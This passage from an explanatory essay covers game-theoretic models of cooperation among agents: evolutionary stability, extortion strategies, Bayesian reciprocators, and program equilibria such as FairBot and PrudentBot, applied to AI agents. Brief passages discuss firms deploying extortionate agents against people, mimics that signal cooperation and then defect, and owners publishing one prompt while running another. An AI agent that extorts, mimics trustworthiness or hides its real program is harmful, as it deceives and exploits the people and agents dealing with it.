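Imhof and his coauthors analyzed how these strategies compete in a large population, with very long games and occasional mistakes. They defined the game by the cost *c* of cooperating and the benefit *b* it gives the other player; the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 correspond to *c* = 1 and *b* = 3. When the only strategies are always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat, the population spends nearly all its time defecting, the reverse of the 2005 result. Because tit-for-tat agents keep feuding, unconditional cooperators earn more than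 they do and spread by selection, without needing drift. Defectors then replace the cooperators. The chance of escaping from defection shrinks exponentially as the population grows, while the chances of the other two steps don't.

Win-stay, lose-shift can sustain cooperation if *b*/*c* is high enough. A defector collects *b* from it every other round, an average of *b*/2 per round, while two win-stay, lose-shift agents each get *b* − *c*, so cooperating with it is better when *b*/*c* > 2. Win-stay, lose-shift needs *b*/*c* > 3 to earn more than defectors when each strategy has half the population. Without tit for tat, the population settles on win-stay, lose-shift only if *b*/*c* is above 3 when selection is weak, or above about 3.6 when it is strong. Adding tit for tat lowers the threshold to 2 because it helps break up populations of defectors, although it never prevails itself.

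The change around the threshold is abrupt. In a population of 10,000 with *c* = 1, always defect accounted for 92% of the time at *b* = 2, but win-stay, lose-shift accounted for 97% at *b* = 2.5.

Imhof and colleagues also tried *generous tit for tat*, which returns cooperation but forgives some defections. A version that forgave one defection in ten, enough to end feuds, prevailed 67% of the time at *b* = 2, where win-stay, lose-shift did badly. When it forgave half of all defections, defecting became profitable, so its share was 6% and always defect was back to 89%.

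### Whether mistakes make cooperation stable

When players sometimes make mistakes, every history of play occurs occasionally, which removes many of the payoff ties that neutral mutants depend on. If a strategy's response is strictly best after every history when its partner uses the same strategy, it does better than any rare mutant and is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).

Tit for tat still fails because retaliating against a tit-for-tat partner who has defected by mistake starts a feud with an average payoff of 2.29 at δ = 0.75, while letting the mistake pass restores cooperation, with a payoff of 3. In 1990, Fudenberg and Eric Maskin considered all strategies of finite complexity in a framework that allows for mistakes. Imhof and colleagues report that in this framework win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable and tit for tat is not.

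Jeffrey Lorberbaum and three colleagues examined the 16 deterministic strategies that remember only the last round. Clemens (2013), in *n-Move Memory Evolutionarily Stable Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, summarises their result, which is that three of the 16 are stable when players make mistakes:

- Always defect is stable for all payoffs.
- Win-stay, lose-shift is stable if 2R > T + P.
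- A strategy that cooperates only after mutual cooperation is stable if R + 2S < 3P.

The first two qualify with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, but only always defect qualifies with the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The list may be unreliable, because David Housman, who reviewed Clemens's draft, was fairly convinced that the original proof was wrong. Still, the calculation above gives the same condition for win-stay, lose-shift when δ is close to 1.

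For payoffs that make one round of punishment too mild, Clemens proposed strategies that respond to a defection with *n* rounds of defection and then return to cooperation. A defector gets T once and at most P for the next *n* rounds, so defecting doesn't pay if (*n* + 1)R > T + *n*P. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, two rounds of punishment are enough, since the defector averages 7/3 over the three rounds and a cooperator gets 3. A designer can always find a long enough punishment, at least in very long games.

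Allowing for mistakes shows that the evolutionary objection doesn't hold for all repeated games, but how much protection mistakes provide depends on how common they are. Suppose each move goes wrong with a small probability ε. At δ = 0.75, an unconditional cooperator in a population of win-stay, lose-shift agents earns about 15ε less than they do. If 1% of moves go wrong, that is 0.15 out of 3, or 5%, and selection in a population of 1,000 will reliably remove the unconditional cooperator. If only one move in 10,000 goes wrong, the disadvantage is 0.05%, which is too small to have much effect in a population of that size, and the unconditional cooperator drifts almost as if it were neutral.

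Very reliable agents could therefore be more exposed to drift than agents that occasionally make mistakes. In principle, a designer could have agents defect now and then to test whether others still respond, but each test would slightly reduce cooperation.

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) also does not rule out change in a finite population, where even a disadvantaged strategy can reach a large share by chance. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulations produced cycles even when players occasionally made mistakes.

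### When agents see different things

Both players can see a mistaken move. Cooperation is harder to sustain if each player gets its own imperfect signal of what the other did and doesn't know what signal the other got. Economists call this *private monitoring*. Their usual example is a cartel in which each firm sees only its own sales. Poor sales might mean that a rival secretly cut its price, or just that demand was weak.

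Punishment then becomes hard to justify. If everyone is supposed to be cooperating, an agent that sees an apparent defection should conclude that the signal was probably wrong. Punishing an innocent partner might also start a cycle of retaliation. But if nobody punishes, everyone can defect without consequence. The most common solution in the literature is a *belief-free equilibrium*, in which each player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history of play, and so has no reason to depart from its strategy. It is called belief-free because a player doesn't need to work out what its partner has seen.

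Generous tit for tat can illustrate this. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.75, suppose it forgives exactly 5/9 of defections. Cooperating costs its partner 1 now, and raises the chance that it will cooperate next round by 4/9. That is worth 0.75 × 4/9 × 3 = 1, so the partner is indifferent. (Noisy signals would change the number but not the reasoning.)

Indifference keeps the arrangement in equilibrium but also makes it easy to invade. An unconditional defector earns 3 against this strategy, the same as the strategy's users earn with each other. Two defectors earn 1 each when they meet, while a user of the strategy averages only 1/3 against a defector. So defectors do as well as the strategy's users at first, and better as defectors become more common.

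Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, proved that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every belief-free equilibrium with any cooperation is open to a short series of invasions that ends in permanent defection. For most of those in the literature, one invasion is enough. Each invader has a selective advantage from the start, so no neutral drift is needed. Heller also found that when the players' signals are independent of each other given their moves, every mechanism then known could produce only defection as a stable outcome. Whether a new mechanism could make cooperation stable was an open question.

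Stable cooperation is possible if the signals are strongly correlated, so that both players see nearly the same thing, or if the players can tell each other what they saw. Designers may therefore gain more from a shared record of what each agent did than from a clever rule for responding to it.

### Extortion and generosity

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player in a very long repeated game can control how both players' payoffs are related, whatever the other player does. Strategies that do this are called *zero-determinant* strategies, and a player using one needs to remember only the last round. Press and Dyson also showed that a longer memory doesn't help the opponent, because an opponent who remembers only the last round can achieve the same results.

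A short argument shows how this works. Let player X cooperate with probability p₁ after mutual cooperation, p₂ after cooperating with a defector, p₃ after defecting on a cooperator and p₄ after mutual defection. Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds in which these four outcomes occur over a long game. X cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of rounds. By X's own rule, that share must also equal p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. Subtracting one from the other gives

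(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.

The opponent's behaviour affects the shares, but this equation holds whatever the opponent does. X can therefore choose the four probabilities so that the equation relates the two players' payoffs. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and X wants its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times the opponent's.

| X's move, opponent's move | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
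|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's payoff minus 1 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Opponent's payoff minus 1 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| X's gain minus three times the opponent's | −4 | −13 | 7 | 0 |
| The same, divided by 26 | −2/13 | −1/2 | 7/26 | 0 |
| X's probability of cooperating | 11/13 | 1/2 | 7/26 | 0 |

The fourth row supplies the multipliers in the equation, and adding 1 to the first two gives the probabilities. Because the weighted sum of that row must be zero, X's average gain over 1, the payoff when both defect, is always three times the opponent's. Against an unconditional cooperator, X averages 3.73 and the cooperator 1.91. The opponent can refuse to cooperate, but then both get 1. Anything that raises the opponent's payoff raises X's by three times as much. Press and Dyson called this *extortion*.

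Extortion does badly under natural selection. When two extortioners meet, each has to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything, so both get 1. An unconditional cooperator gets 1.91 against extortioners, so it can invade a population of them. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed in 2013 that extortion strategies are not evolutionarily stable unless they can recognise each other and behave differently when they meet.

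Extortion can help cooperation begin. Among unconditional defectors, an extortioner ends up defecting and earns the same payoff of 1 as everyone else, so extortion can spread by drift. Once extortioners are common, cooperators can invade. Christian Hilbe, Nowak and Karl Sigmund concluded in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) that extortion can help cooperation evolve but can't be the outcome of evolution. They made an exception for encounters between two separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it, where extortioners don't have to play each other.

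*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports an experiment in which people played against computer programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. The extortionate programs scored significantly higher, and half of them scored more than they would have from mutual cooperation. People cooperated with them as often as with the generous programs, and cooperated more as the game went on. A firm whose agents mostly meet people, or other agents that adapt to them, may therefore have a reason to choose an extortionate strategy, even though that strategy would fail in a population of its own copies.

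Generous strategies use the same mathematics but measure payoffs against mutual cooperation. If the two players fall short of that payoff, the generous player accepts the larger shortfall. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, one generous strategy always returns cooperation and forgives 2/11 of defections (about 18%). Against a player who always defects, it averages 0.82 and the defector averages 1.55. Mutual cooperation would give each player 3, so the generous player falls short by 2.18 and the defector by 1.45, a ratio of 1.5 to 1.

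Generous players can survive even though they lose to every opponent that defects, because they get 3 from each other, and in a large population those encounters matter more than coming out ahead in any one match. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated how generous a strategy can be while remaining robust, meaning that no mutant has a better chance of taking over than a neutral one would. Under weak selection in a population of N, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust if its loss is no more than (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times its opponent's, or about twice in a large population. With the payoffs used here, a strategy that always returns cooperation can then forgive no more than 2/7 of defections, or about 29%.

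In their simulations, populations of 100 that started with extortioners evolved towards generosity when only zero-determinant strategies could arise. When any strategy with a one-round memory could arise, populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than chance would predict. These strategies make up a tiny part of all the possibilities, so this may still be a small share of the time. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust in their analysis, although it succeeded against the few rivals that Imhof and colleagues considered.

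Their definition of robustness also allows neutral mutants to take over by drift. Unconditional cooperators are such mutants, at least when nobody makes mistakes, so generosity does not block the usual route to defection. Designers can still use generosity to keep mistakes from causing repeated retaliation, without giving defectors an immediate advantage.

### When the payoffs change too

So far, the payoffs have stayed fixed while strategies evolved. Stewart and Plotkin (2014) let both change in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*. Each agent in a population of 100 had its own cost *C* of cooperating and its own benefit *B* from a partner's cooperation, starting at *C* = 1 and *B* = 3. Mutations could change these values, but a higher benefit always came with a higher cost, following *B* = 1.25*C* + 1.75.

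Cooperation did well until the payoffs began to evolve, and then it collapsed. Cooperators each receive *B* − *C*, so selection favours higher values of both when the benefit rises by more than the cost. If the cost rises from 1 to 5 and the benefit from 3 to 8, the payoff from mutual cooperation rises from 2 to 3. But the ratio of benefit to cost, which determines how many cooperative strategies can resist invasion, falls from 3 to 1.6. Under the paper's formula for strong selection, win-stay, lose-shift is robust only if the ratio is above 2, the same figure that Imhof and colleagues found. The strategy stops being robust once the cost passes 2.33, even though the payoff from mutual cooperation is then higher than at the start. The average payoff in the population often fell even as the potential reward for cooperating rose.

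The collapse also happened when mutations to payoffs were rarer than mutations to strategies, so it didn't depend on payoffs changing quickly. It depended on how costs and benefits were linked. When benefits could rise without costs rising, cooperation remained stable. When each agent's costs rose faster than its benefits, selection reduced both, and cooperation became more common but yielded lower payoffs.

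If AI agents cooperated well on small transactions, their users might start trusting them with larger ones, where each side risks more for a proportionally smaller gain. A strategy that was safe for small transactions could then fail, so designers would have to monitor the ratio of benefit to cost as well as how often agents cooperate.

### Adding a little assortment

In all these models, agents meet at random. Van Veelen, García, Rand and Nowak also studied populations in which agents are somewhat more likely to meet others with the same strategy. This *assortment* can arise without agents recognising each other, for example when they copy their neighbours and also play with them. In the simulations, repetition alone led mostly to defection, but adding a small amount of assortment was enough for high levels of cooperation.

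A small tendency for agents to meet their own strategy can let tit for tat spread among defectors. Assume payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.75, with each agent meeting its own strategy with probability *r* and otherwise meeting a random member of the population. A rare tit-for-tat agent among defectors then earns 3*r* + 0.75(1 − *r*), while the defectors earn 1. Without this tendency, tit for tat would need one sixth of the population before it could spread. With it, even rare tit-for-tat agents do better than defectors once *r* exceeds 1/9, so a population of defectors can't last.

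Cooperation also becomes harder to undermine, because rare defectors now sometimes meet each other and get only 1. At *r* = 1/9, defectors can invade a tit-for-tat population only once unconditional cooperators make up 2/3 of it, up from 5/9. At *r* = 1/3, defectors can't invade even if everyone cooperates unconditionally, so repetition is no longer needed.

Assortment of 1/9 thus removes the barrier that protects defection and raises the one that protects cooperation. The population can still cycle, but it leaves defection faster and cooperation more slowly. The operator of a closed marketplace may find this level of assortment easier to arrange than a better strategy.

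### An agent that infers motives

The strategies described so far react to moves by fixed rules. A person who sees someone refuse to help would usually ask why, and might excuse a refusal that was accidental or deserved. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues built an agent that reasons this way, the *Bayesian Reciprocator*.

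A Bayesian Reciprocator maximises its own payoff plus the payoff of every other player, with each of those payoffs multiplied by its belief that the player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. It values a partner's payoff as much as its own if it is certain that the partner is of its own type, and acts selfishly if it is certain that the partner isn't. If it can give up 1 to give a partner 3, it will do so when its belief is above 1/3, because 3 times the belief is then more than the 1 it gives up.

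It begins with a belief of 50% and updates it by Bayes' rule after each move, allowing for the chance that the move was an accident. Suppose the only other types are selfish agents and altruists who value everyone equally, each with a prior probability of 25%, and that 2.5% of moves are accidents. If the partner refuses to give on its first move, the belief falls from 50% to about 5%, and the agent stops cooperating. But if the partner gives twice and then refuses, the belief stays at about 66%, because an accident is now the more likely explanation. Tit for tat would retaliate in either case.

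The agent also considers what its partner believes. A partner that refuses to help after the agent has refused might be a fellow reciprocator that has lost trust, so the agent counts the refusal less heavily against it. Tracking what each player thinks the other thinks could go on forever. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoided this by having agents track only the beliefs that follow from what both players have seen.

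The first test of the Bayesian Reciprocator used a setting where every interaction was a new game, with different payoffs and numbers of options. Populations had ten members, who mostly copied whichever types earned more and occasionally switched at random. Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs interacted at least three times. With nine interactions, they outcompeted selfish agents as long as fewer than about 30% of moves were accidental.

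The Bayesian Reciprocator then competed in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in populations of 100, against always defect, always cooperate, tit for tat, generous tit for tat, win-stay, lose-shift, an extortionate strategy and a strategy called Forgiver. The older cooperative strategies broke down when more than 10% of moves were accidents, but the Bayesian Reciprocator still prevailed at two to three times that rate. It also sustained cooperation in shorter games and with lower ratios of benefit to cost. The results held when every deterministic strategy with a one-round memory could compete.

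Agents that never met the same partner twice could also cooperate if they could watch how others behaved. But when observers misperceived 7.5% or more of the moves, they disagreed about who could be trusted, and selfish agents took over.

These results are compatible with García and van Veelen's view that smarter strategies don't stop the cycles, because their theorem covers the Bayesian Reciprocator too. If nobody makes mistakes, an altruist among Bayesian Reciprocators does as well as they do and can spread by drift. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that neutral and even disadvantaged types can take over and cause cycles, so they report the share of time each type prevails. They found evidence that intelligence can make the cooperative part of the cycle much longer, particularly when mistakes are common.

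Their simulations also left out two things that would put the agent at a disadvantage. Reasoning about other minds carried no fitness penalty, though even a small penalty can matter in a large population. In the prisoner's dilemma, none of the agent's rivals remembered more than one round, so none could build up trust and then exploit it. In the example above, a partner that gives twice could then refuse three times before the agent's belief fell below 1/3. A mutant designed to do this near the end of a game of known length would profit from the same patience that lets the agent forgive accidents.

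## Agents that can recognise each other or read each other's programs

In the repeated game, an agent can judge its partner only by past moves. A designed agent could instead reveal in advance how it will act, which makes cooperation possible even in a single round. García and van Veelen's theorem does not cover such a game.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Philosophers studied this idea before it was widely applied to software. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier asked whether purely self-interested people have a reason to become people who keep agreements. He compared two dispositions. *Straightforward maximisers* always take the action that benefits them most, so they defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. *Constrained maximisers* cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return, and defect against everyone else.

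Gauthier assumed that people can read each other's dispositions fairly well but not perfectly. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other, and so cooperate, with probability *p*. A constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward maximiser wrongly cooperates with probability *q*. All other encounters end in mutual defection.

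Constrained maximisers therefore start from P, gain R − P when they recognise each other, and lose P − S when someone takes advantage of them. Their expected payoff is

P + *rp*(R − P) − (1 − *r*)*q*(P − S).

Straightforward maximisers get P unless they manage to exploit a constrained maximiser, so they expect

P + *rq*(T − P).

Subtracting P from both and dividing by *rq*(R − P) shows that constrained maximisers do better when

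*p*/*q* > (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − *r*)(P − S)/(*r*(R − P)).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 1.5 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*). If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must be more than twice as likely to recognise each other as to be exploited when they meet a defector. If they are a tenth of the population, they must be more than six times as likely.

Like tit for tat, constrained maximisers spread only once they exceed a threshold share of the population. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, that threshold is one sixteenth. Below it, they lose more by mistaking defectors for cooperators than they gain from each other. The threshold disappears only if they never make that mistake.

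Imperfect recognition helps a population of constrained maximisers resist invasion by unconditional cooperators. When recognition fails, a constrained maximiser defects and gets 1, but an unconditional cooperator still cooperates and gets 0. At *p* = 0.9, unconditional cooperators therefore earn about 0.1 less than the constrained maximisers, so selection works against them. If recognition were perfect, they would be neutral mutants and could spread by drift, which would let defectors invade.

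MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out Gauthier's argument in two steps. It is rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate, because people who have it do better, and once someone has it, it is rational to act on it. Critics doubted the second step, because someone whose partner has already decided to trust them would still gain by defecting, and Gauthier never explained what stops them. This problem is easier to solve for a program, because its disposition is its code. If a program runs the code it showed its partner, it can't depart from that code once the partner has decided to trust it.

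Franssen, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argued that Gauthier's reasoning fits a single actor joining a population of simple rule-followers but breaks down when two rational actors choose their dispositions at the same time. Deployed programs are rule-followers, so the reasoning applies rather well to them but less well to the firms that choose them.

### Danielson's reciprocal cooperator

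Another philosopher, Peter Danielson, turned these dispositions into programs. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he built what he called moral robots, which did better than amoral competitors in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. The robots met only once, but each could recognise the other's strategy before choosing a move (Philipps 1994, *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*).

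One of them, the *conditional cooperator*, follows Gauthier's rule and cooperates with anyone who will cooperate. Danielson thought this missed possible gains, because it cooperates even with agents who would cooperate anyway. His *reciprocal cooperator* cooperates only with those whose cooperation depends on its own, and defects against unconditional cooperators. Philipps compares the two to merchants, the first of whom always sells at a fair price, while the second does so only if the buyer bargains for it.

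Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson replied with an evolutionary argument that amounts to an early account of indirect invasion. Conditional cooperators support unconditional cooperators, who support the defectors that exploit them. Reciprocal cooperators drive out the unconditional cooperators, which leaves the defectors with nobody to exploit. Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes.

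He also thought the argument fails once real people replace the rabbits. A state that reasoned this way would get rid of careless consumers to put swindlers out of business. So Danielson's strategy may protect cooperation, but a designer who adopted it would release agents that exploit anyone too trusting to check.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Danielson's robots were an early case of what game theorists now call a *program game*. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other's source code as input, and the programs then choose the moves. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In *Program equilibrium*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) trace the idea to J. V. Howard in 1988 and credit Moshe Tennenholtz with formalising it in 2004.

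Both considered a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other. If one player switches to a different program, the remaining copy defects and the player who switched gets a payoff of at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

The exact-copy program is a strong defence against invasion. Residents running it defect against any mutant, whatever it does, because its text differs from theirs. They earn 3 from each other while a mutant earns at most 1 from them, so the program is a strict equilibrium and has no neutral mutants. No strategy in the error-free repeated game can match this, because a mutant there can tie with the residents by making the same moves.

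The exact-copy program also spreads easily among defectors, even when it is rare. It scores 1 against an unconditional defector, the same as defectors score against each other, and 3 against a copy of itself. Unlike tit for tat, it never loses the first round to a defector, so two copies are enough for it to start spreading.

However, the program also defects against harmless variants of itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs would defect against each other if one had an extra comment in its code, or if one were written in Python and the other in C++. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of these programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

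Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are hard to update. Suppose a firm fixes a bug and releases a new version, which defects against the old one and is defected against in return. If a share *x* of the population has switched, the new version earns 1 + 2*x* and the old one earns 1 + 2(1 − *x*), so the new version earns less until half the population has it. The firm could give each program a list of approved versions, but Barasz and colleagues consider this a makeshift fix because someone outside the system has to decide which programs belong on the list.

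Exact matching doesn't single out cooperation either. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, much like the one for repeated games, so a clique can sustain almost any outcome.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A designer would like a program that works out what the other program will do rather than just reading its text. It could try running the other program, but if that program does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes.

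Barasz and colleagues used mathematical proof instead. Their program *FairBot* cooperates if it finds a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

When two FairBots meet, they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft. This is much less obvious, because each program seems to be waiting for the other to commit first, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and none answered correctly at first.

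The proof uses a result from logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem is that a formal system can prove X if it can prove the statement "if there is a proof of X, then X is true". Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second one does.

1. By design, the first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of B, and the second cooperates if there is a proof of A.
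2. So if A and B both have proofs, A and B are both true.
3. Any proof of the combined statement "A and B" yields a proof of each half.
4. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
5. The formal system can itself carry out steps 1 to 4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

Löb's theorem holds for roughly the following reason. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then both FairBots cooperate". Suppose that L is provable. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that L is provable. From L and the fact that L is provable, it can prove that both FairBots cooperate, and by step 4 they do. This reasoning shows that if L is provable, then both FairBots cooperate. That is what L asserts, so the reasoning amounts to a proof of L. Since L is provable, both FairBots cooperate.

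Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection seems just as consistent at first sight. They do so because FairBot acts on finding a proof of cooperation and has no corresponding rule for a proof of defection.

None of this depends on how the programmers wrote the two FairBots. They can use different programming languages, and even somewhat different formal systems.

The original FairBot could search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and showed that two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. His result covers any two programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the other will cooperate, provided that their limits are somewhat higher when the opponent's code is longer. But the limits may need to be very high, and Barasz and colleagues warn that the computations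 might be intractably long. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) add in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

More generally, intuition is a poor guide to these games. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* gives examples of programs that cooperate with each other when one would expect them to defect, and examples of the reverse.

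### PrudentBot and the unconditional cooperator

FairBot is a program version of Gauthier's conditional cooperator, and Danielson's complaint applies to it too, because it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues think cooperating with such a program is a mistake. Their example is someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could in principle have mutated into something nastier but didn't, so the patient is formally in a prisoner's dilemma with an unconditional cooperator. Yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it.

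So they designed *PrudentBot*, which cooperates only if it can prove two things. Its opponent must cooperate with PrudentBot, and it must defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test. (PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger formal system for that test. To show that FairBot defects against a defector, one has to rule out a bogus proof that the defector cooperates, and this means assuming that FairBot's own formal system is consistent.)

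The second test has to involve a third party. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a program of this general kind considers only how its opponent treats it, it cannot cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with unconditional cooperators, because it cannot tell the two apart.

In the repeated game, an agent can tell a retaliator from an unconditional cooperator only by defecting. PrudentBot can tell them apart without giving up any cooperation, because it can read the other agent's program.

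The table gives the payoffs when these programs meet once, using 4, 3, 1 and 0.

| Payoff to the row program | vs always cooperate | vs always defect | vs exact-copy | vs FairBot | vs PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Exact-copy** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

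### Whether proof keeps invaders out

Barasz and colleagues worked out which agents cooperate with which, but they didn't study evolving populations. The rest of this argument is inferred from their match results.

FairBot has the same weakness as tit for tat. In a population of FairBots, unconditional cooperators earn 3, the same as FairBots do, so they can spread by drift. If they make up a share *y* of the population, a rare defector earns 4*y* + (1 − *y*), which is more than 3 once *y* exceeds 2/3. The threshold for tit for tat approaches the same value in very long games.

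Tit for tat recovers from such an invasion only if it still makes up more than one sixth of the population, but FairBot has no such minimum. If *f* is the share of FairBots and *d* the share of defectors, FairBot's payoff exceeds the population average by 2*fd*, which is positive whenever both are present. Defectors can spread for a while by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, but FairBots grow throughout and eventually push them out. Defectors win only if drift has eliminated FairBot, and even then a couple of new FairBots would start to spread at once.

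Unconditional cooperators cannot directly replace PrudentBots. PrudentBots get 3 from each other but give unconditional cooperators 0, so selection quickly removes the unconditional cooperators. But FairBot and PrudentBot each earn 3 against the other, so FairBot is a neutral mutant. It can replace PrudentBot by drift, and then unconditional cooperators can replace FairBot.

This indirect route is slow because FairBot can take over only by chance. Until the PrudentBots are almost gone, unconditional cooperators do worse than everyone else. If unconditional cooperators do become common, both defectors and PrudentBots can exploit them, earning 4 from each one they meet. But a PrudentBot also gets 3 when it meets another PrudentBot, which a defector does not get when it meets another defector.

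A designer could try to block this detour with a stricter program that also refuses to cooperate with FairBot, because FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators. But a variant that passes the new test without applying it to others would earn the same payoff as the residents, and it could drift in instead. Any finite list of tests seems to miss some form of leniency. The exact-copy program avoids this problem only because it rejects every variant, including harmless ones.

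New arrivals could also change the mix of programs in a population. Barasz and colleagues describe *TrollBot*, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector. A small inflow of TrollBots into a population of FairBots would favour unconditional cooperators, which score 3 against TrollBot while FairBot scores 1. Suspicious tit for tat plays the same part in Boyd and Lorberbaum's argument, where it rewards the more forgiving strategy. For any two of these proof-based programs that behave differently, someone could write a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other, so no program is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally, which makes random mutation less of a concern, but people could still write such programs to cause trouble.

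The objection therefore holds only in a weaker form. Programs that judge each other by behaviour can still drift towards gullibility. But defection no longer has the protection it had in the repeated game, so cooperation should return much faster after a collapse.

### Cooperating by simulation

A program can simulate its opponent without getting stuck in an endless loop of simulations. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates outright with some small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation usually starts another, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating. Each program above it in the chain copies that move, so both original programs cooperate. With ε = 0.05, the chain contains 19 simulations on average.

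This program works even on opponents that nobody could prove anything about, such as neural networks, as long as it can run them. It is also compatible with FairBot, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) discusses. If FairBot could prove that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot would cooperate and the simulating program would copy it, which is the form of implication that Löb's theorem requires.

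Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, since it "starts" by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. He shows that programs built from strategies for the repeated game inherit those strategies' properties, including the bad ones. Against an unconditional defector, the program wrongly cooperates with probability ε, so it can spread among defectors only if its share of the population exceeds ε/(2(1 − ε)). At ε = 0.25 that threshold is one sixth, the same as tit for tat's at δ = 0.75. Unconditional cooperators do as well as the program when there are no defectors, so they can drift in, and defectors can invade once the cooperators' share passes 5/9, as with tit for tat. A smaller ε lowers the share the program needs to spread among defectors, but it lengthens the chains of simulation and doesn't prevent drift.

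Simulating opponents this way fails with three or more players. If a program simulates two opponents, and each of those simulates two more, the number of simulations keeps growing and the process may never end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always help. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 might only be punishing player 3, and player 1 wouldn't know whom to blame. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how deep the simulations go, and each program passes a shortened copy to the programs it simulates, so the process always ends. Their programs can reach almost any outcome that gives every player more than it could secure alone. No program that relies on simulation can reach all of those outcomes without the shared numbers.

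### Secret handshakes and mimics

An agent could be recognised by a signal, without showing its whole program. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson described a mutant that sends a signal without lowering its own payoff. It plays the established strategy against anyone who doesn't send the signal and a better one with anyone who does. The mutant does as well against the existing population as its members do against each other, and it does better when it meets its own kind, so it spreads. Biologists and economists call this the *secret handshake*.

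Robson's argument concerns games with several evolutionarily stable outcomes, some better than others. In such games nobody gains by faking the handshake, because once the other player has switched to the better outcome, the best reply is to go along with it. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, agents that cooperate with anyone who gives the handshake can invade a population of defectors. But a mimic that gives the handshake and then defects earns 4 from each cooperator, so it spreads as soon as it appears.

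The programs above are safe from this kind of mimicry because the signal is the program itself. A mimic could copy the exact-copy program's signal only by becoming an exact copy, and then it would cooperate. All of this assumes that the program an agent shows is the one that chooses its move. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their set-up.

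That is a lot to assume for AI agents. An agent built on a language model has a base model, a prompt and surrounding software, and a change to any of them can change its behaviour. Its owner could publish one prompt and run another. Even if the owner runs the published program, that program might call a model on the owner's servers that the opponent cannot inspect. A trusted third party could run both programs on its own machines, but this would add a mediator to the game.

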